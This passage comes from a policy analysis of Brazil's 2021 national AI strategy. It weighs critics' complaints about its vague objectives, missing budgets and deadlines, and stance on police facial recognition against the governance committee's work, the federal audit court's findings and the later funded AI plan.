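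After presenting these risks, the ministry neither endorsed police use of facial recognition nor proposed to stop it. Antunes and Vicentin are right that its position is unclear. But the actions, which include impact reports, statistics and a sandbox, make sense only if the police go on using such systems. In practice the ministry's approach was closer to Microsoft's proposal than to the moratorium Idec had suggested, although Microsoft wanted a law on facial recognition and the ministry proposed only one on data protection.

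One of Hernández and colleagues' informants went further and thought the strategy seemed to prioritize expanding the use of facial recognition. The chapter begins with the benefits, including the hope that video monitoring will let the police prevent crimes instead of reacting to them. But none of its actions involves adding cameras, so this reading is probably too strong.

### Ethics in place of human rights

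One informant in the same study complained more broadly that the strategy mainly applied ethical standards, whereas their own proposals had used human rights as the standard for judging AI systems. They thought the ministry had put promoting AI ahead of critically examining it, including the claim that technology can solve social problems.

The distinction between human rights and ethical principles matters because human rights are already part of Brazilian law. Someone whose rights a public body violates can go to court, but someone treated contrary to an ethical principle may have no recourse unless a law or contract includes that principle. One of the strategy's actions promotes respect for human rights in AI systems, and the governance chapter lists human rights impact reports among the assessments that some sectors may need. Ethics is much more prominent, though, and the objectives mention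 ethical principles rather than human rights. This emphasis was present before the ministry handled the replies, because it had asked participants which *ethical* principles Brazil should observe.

Magrani (2021), in *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial*, criticised the strategy more broadly, for arriving late and for not covering all the dimensions and challenges of AI governance. Participants in the consultation had raised some of what is missing, such as the moratorium Idec proposed, while other suggestions have recognisable counterparts in the text. If the ministry had published a short reply to the main proposals, participants would have known whether it had rejected the missing ones or overlooked them.

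In the strategy's closing remarks, MCTI credits the private sector, research institutions, academia and the different levels of government with collaborating. It does not mention civil society organisations or individuals, who together posted most of the comments.

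## Was the strategy too vague to carry out?

Within a week of the strategy's publication, Eduardo Magrani, a lawyer and Harvard University affiliate, called it "a strategy without a strategy" in an interview with the news site Mobile Time (Paiva, *A EBIA é uma estratégia sem estratégia, diz Eduardo Magrani*, 15 April 2021). He made three complaints of unequal merit: that the ministry had no workable concept of AI, that it had chosen no priorities specific to Brazil, and that it had not named the responsible bodies or the budget.

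The last two criticisms came mostly from Fabro Steibel, the executive director of ITS Rio. He told Nunes, in *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante* (2021), that the strategy lacked deadlines, priorities and investment, and that he could not tell from it where to put resources. ITS Rio had expected a national plan with targets and programmes, so he was probably judging the strategy by that standard. Among academics, Antunes and Vicentin made a similar but narrower criticism of the policing chapter.

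Magrani and Steibel both preferred an earlier government plan for internet-connected devices, but Nunes says the government had not yet effectively implemented that plan either. A detailed plan can also fail, so vagueness explains at most part of what happened to the AI strategy.

### The definition of AI

Magrani asked how the government could design a strategy for something it did not understand, and thought that countries such as Germany and Colombia had started from a fuller concept of AI. But MCTI does define AI. The ministry notes that no definition is generally accepted and adopts the OECD's, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by humans. It also includes the OECD's account of how such a system works: sensors collect data, the operational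 logic processes them, actuators change the environment, and the cycle repeats.

This definition is usable, and Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU (2024), also turned to the OECD's definition three years later. Magrani was wrong on this point, and wrong to claim that the strategy lacked the minimum ethical principles found elsewhere. The ministry bases the strategy on the five OECD principles and lists seven other international documents on AI ethics and policy. It says much less about how to apply them, as Magrani also complained.

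A better objection to the definition is that the ministry never draws the boundaries it calls necessary in its introduction, between machine learning, big data, expert systems, automation and so on. It just groups machine learning, robotics, and language, speech and image recognition under AI. That does little harm in a research policy, but it matters when the government promises to use AI in a certain number of services. The TCU counts spam filters as AI, and even linear regression, a statistical technique that it dates to 1805. With a definition that broad, a department could meet such a promise without doing anything new.

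### Priorities for Brazil

Magrani described the strategy as a collage of international analysis with little that was Brazilian. He contrasted it with China's aim of world leadership and France's emphasis on regulation to protect human rights. He also cited India, telling Paiva that it was betting on hardware, though Nunes reports him citing its software. He suggested that Brazil build on its advanced farming technology and its investment in smart cities.

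The ministry mentions farming and cities as promising fields, but it leaves the choice of priorities for later. It also cites a fair amount of evidence about Brazil. The country had 26 AI start-ups in 2018, compared with 1,393 in the United States. A national database of researchers' CVs listed 4,429 AI specialists in October 2019, most in universities, federal institutes and research centres, and few in technology companies.

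These figures point to a fairly specific problem: Brazil had AI researchers but few companies to employ them. The ministry could have built a strategy around this problem, but the research chapter instead proposes "connections and partnerships" between government, companies and universities, which almost any country could propose. Magrani was mostly right on this point, although the ministry's diagnosis is more specific to Brazil than its remedies.

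Magrani also said that a strategic plan should rest on data, and the ministry was sometimes careless with its data. MCTI gives $13.9 billion as the expected size of the world AI market in 2025, but the market report in its footnote covers only conversational AI, such as chatbots. The next paragraph includes a forecast that global investment in AI would reach $52 billion by 2021. Readers would have learned little about how much Brazil should spend by comparing the two figures.

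### Who, when and how much

The most serious complaint is that the strategy lacks responsible bodies, deadlines and funding, and the text supports it. None of the 73 strategic actions names a responsible body or a sum of money. Only one has a deadline, and it is also the only one with a numerical target. Twenty-five, about a third, begin with a verb meaning to encourage, promote or foster, so the ministry could claim to have carried them out after holding a few events.

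The ministry knew that the strategy lacked indicators, since one of the planned actions is to define them, both in general and for sectors such as farming, finance and health. In the chapter on business, the ministry also writes that investment programmes should set specific objectives and measures of success, including cost, accuracy and the effect on fundamental rights. This is good advice that the ministry did not apply to the strategy itself, though it could have.

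The ministry suggests directing more of the national science and technology fund to AI but does not say how much. In 2018, Germany announced €3 billion over five years, according to Nunes.

The lack of clearly assigned responsibility matters even more because the science ministry does not control much of what it proposed to change. It does not set the school curriculum, run the police or make other departments' purchases. The ordinance required it to coordinate the work, but the strategy did not clearly assign any action to the education ministry, for example.

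Some actions, however, describe a result that anyone could check, although they have no deadline or responsible body. Examples include creating an AI observatory, drafting a data protection law for policing, and adding introductory courses in data science, linear algebra, calculus and statistics to the optional activities in secondary schools.

### Two actions compared

The first action in the governance chapter is to "structure ecosystems" for governing the use of AI in the public and private sectors. The chapter suggests possible parts, from ethics committees to certificates, but does not specify which are required, how many organisations must adopt them, or who would do the structuring. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the government had carried out the action by 2025, with no clear way to settle the question.

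The one action with a number and a date is to introduce AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022. Paiva told Magrani that the government had not said which services, and Magrani replied that it had not named the bodies responsible or the budget either. This action is still far easier to check than the others, because someone can count the services.

This target comes from the Digital Government Strategy, as the ministry acknowledges in the action itself. The president had adopted that strategy a year earlier in the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 10.332, de 28 de abril de 2020* (2020). The decree also partly answers Magrani, because it made one secretariat in the president's office responsible for coordinating and monitoring the plan, and another in the economy ministry responsible for approving each department's digital plans. Specific offices were therefore responsible for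 the target, but readers had to consult the decree to find out which ones.

The decree shows that the same government could write specific commitments when it wanted to. Most of its initiatives have a number, a deadline or both. Its AI target is listed beside two others that closely resemble a later action in the strategy, on data experiments and research partnerships. The ministry left the number and the date out of that action.

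| Digital Government Strategy (2020) | AI strategy (2021) | Rewording later proposed by a subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022 | The same | Encourage the use of AI products and services in the federal administration |
| Develop at least six research and innovation projects with partners by 2022; set up a laboratory for data experiments | Set up spaces for data experiments with AI and develop research partnerships | Propose a centre for applied research on AI in the public sector |

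The last column comes from the committee that the ministry set up to oversee the strategy. Its subcommittee on the public sector wanted to remove the strategy's only measurable target, and the replacement indicators it suggested still had "XX" in place of numbers. One was AI adoption in "XX" services for the population.

### The case for a loose guide

In the strategy, the ministry (MCTI) presents the objectives as a starting point that it could later break down into specific actions, and calls the strategy a living document that it would have to monitor, evaluate and adjust. On this view, the strategy lacked a budget in April 2021 only because it was too early for one.

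There is some case for a vague strategy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the strategy came out, and a detailed five-year programme from 2021 would have needed rewriting. But a government can also revise a precise target. In 2022 Brazil amended its Digital Government Strategy and cut the target for public services that fill in people's details automatically from 900 to 600. Because the target was a number, anyone comparing the two versions can see the cut, which would not be possible with a vague aim like the AI strategy's on governance ecosystems.

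The defence also depends on the ministry doing the later work, and it is harder to accept because the ministry set no date for that work.

Technology and business circles were more welcoming than the academics and lawyers. Nunes reports that they celebrated the strategy because the government had at last made it official. Fabio Rua, IBM's director of government relations for Latin America, agreed that it was late and could have been better structured, but thought it contained what it needed to and was only a first step. IBM had recently opened an AI research centre in São Paulo with the University of São Paulo and the state research agency, so a sign of official interest was useful to the company even without a budget.

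Rua also said, wrongly, that Brazil was the only country in Latin America with such a strategy. Magrani had just cited Colombia's as a better example. Rua also argued that AI policy should involve every ministry whose field it would strongly affect, including education, labour and agriculture, not just the science ministry. This somewhat supports the critics, because it is close to their complaint that the strategy had not said who was responsible.

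### The governance committee

The ministry did start on the details quickly. The governance committee (Comitê de Governança da EBIA) first met on 7 May 2021, a month after the ordinance, and on 1 July it approved nine subcommittees, one for each axis. Its *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022) numbers the actions from 1 to 73 and gives many of them a coordinator, possible measures and indicators. This partly answered the question of who would do the work.

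Industry associations coordinated four of the nine subcommittees. ABES, the software companies' association, led the one on legislation and ethics, in which Microsoft, IBM and Facebook took part, and ABRIA, the AI industry association, led the one on AI in government. Magrani had complained that the government expected companies and universities to take the lead without making its own role clear, and these appointments suggest that the complaint was justified. An industry association has no authority to order a ministry to adopt AI or a police force to publish its records, though it can organise meetings and write guides.

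The subcommittee on public security was different. The anti-corruption group Transparência Brasil coordinated it, with the justice ministry as deputy, and several digital rights and security organisations took part. It also did some of the most useful work. The strategy had asked for reports with statistics and results, without saying what they should contain. The subcommittee wanted the police to disclose:

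- which AI systems they used, where and for what purpose;
- which databases and personal data the systems drew on;
- how much they cost;
- how many people they directly affected;
- how much of the data collected led to police action;
- what effect they had on vulnerable groups.

This is a good example of how to break down a broad action, and it would also have helped to settle the argument over facial recognition. But the indicator was weaker. For every action on policing, the subcommittee proposed to measure the percentage of its planned initiatives that it had carried out, so it could have scored 100% without any police force publishing a report.

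The governance subcommittee chose the AI observatory as its priority and planned it in some detail, including the subjects it would monitor, such as business adoption, research and jobs, and the databases it would use. The action on governance ecosystems has a one-line note that the subcommittee should work on it with the legislation group. That group was still planning an ethical framework that the governance models would be based on. The notes for two neighbouring actions in the same list appear to be swapped. The note on awareness campaigns repeats the action on sharing AI's benefits between regions, and the note on sharing benefits describes campaigns.

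The committee's monitoring report mostly records plans. It is dated December 2022 but covers events only up to December 2021. It also contains little that could serve as a baseline. The committee counted 17,800 AI publications by researchers at Brazilian institutions since 2013, but it presented the count only as a demonstration of possible methods and warned that the data were incomplete.

### The audit court's findings

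Stronger support for the critics came from the federal audit court. In 2022, the TCU completed a survey of AI in the federal administration that included bodies as different as the intelligence agency and the regulators of water and electricity. It also examined the strategy. As the TCU later summarized them, its findings were that:

1. the objectives were not specific, measurable, realistic and limited in time;
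2. the strategy had no baseline, indicators or targets by which to judge its results;
3. it did not properly set out how its measures would act on the problems and lead to long-term effects;
4. it did not formally establish the bodies needed to govern and manage it;
5. no official rule defined how the government would monitor and evaluate it.

The first two findings confirm much of what Magrani and Steibel had said. The third goes further than either of them. Even with a budget and deadlines, the government would have needed to explain why, for example, encouraging partnerships should lead to more AI companies. The ordinance left the arrangements for governance and evaluation to the ministry, which could change them or let them lapse. This explains the last two findings, which may otherwise seem odd because the governance committee already existed and the ordinance told the ministry to publish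 evaluations.

The court's next decision, number 616 of 2024, dealt with the risk that new AI laws might pose to the strategy, as the court's summary, *Primeira etapa do acompanhamento da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, also explains. The auditors expressly left the question of how well the government had carried out the strategy for a later stage.

Vague objectives made even that narrower task harder. The auditors concluded that regulation could either undermine the strategy or help it. The main bill before the Senate, PL 2338/2023, would impose some duties on all AI systems and heavier ones on high-risk systems. Such duties might hinder the strategy's objective of removing barriers to innovation while advancing its objective on ethical principles. The ministry had never said which objective should take priority, so the auditors had little to measure the bill against.

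The TCU gives some evidence on implementation in passing. At a meeting on 30 October 2023, the ministry told the auditors that it was still preparing its monitoring report for 2022. It had not published a work plan for 2023. The auditors attributed the slowdown to the change of government. That explains only part of the delay, because the previous government had also taken a year to issue its report on 2021.

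The ministry began revising the strategy in December 2023. The auditors had heard that the revision would merge the two axes on education and the workforce, add cybersecurity, and give more attention to public security. These changes in subject matter were sensible, but none would by itself have provided a deadline, a budget or a responsible body.

### A plan with a budget

The government addressed the critics' most practical complaint, the lack of money, in a separate document. In July 2024 it presented the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), a national AI plan with a budget of R$23 billion over four years.

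The Senate's science committee evaluated the 2021 strategy in 2025 at the request of Marcos Pontes. Pontes, by then a senator, had launched the strategy as minister, so he had an obvious interest in the result. The Senate described the strategy as a guiding document, which fits the ministry's original defence. A guide can reasonably leave funding to a later plan, but that plan took more than three years to arrive and came from a different government.
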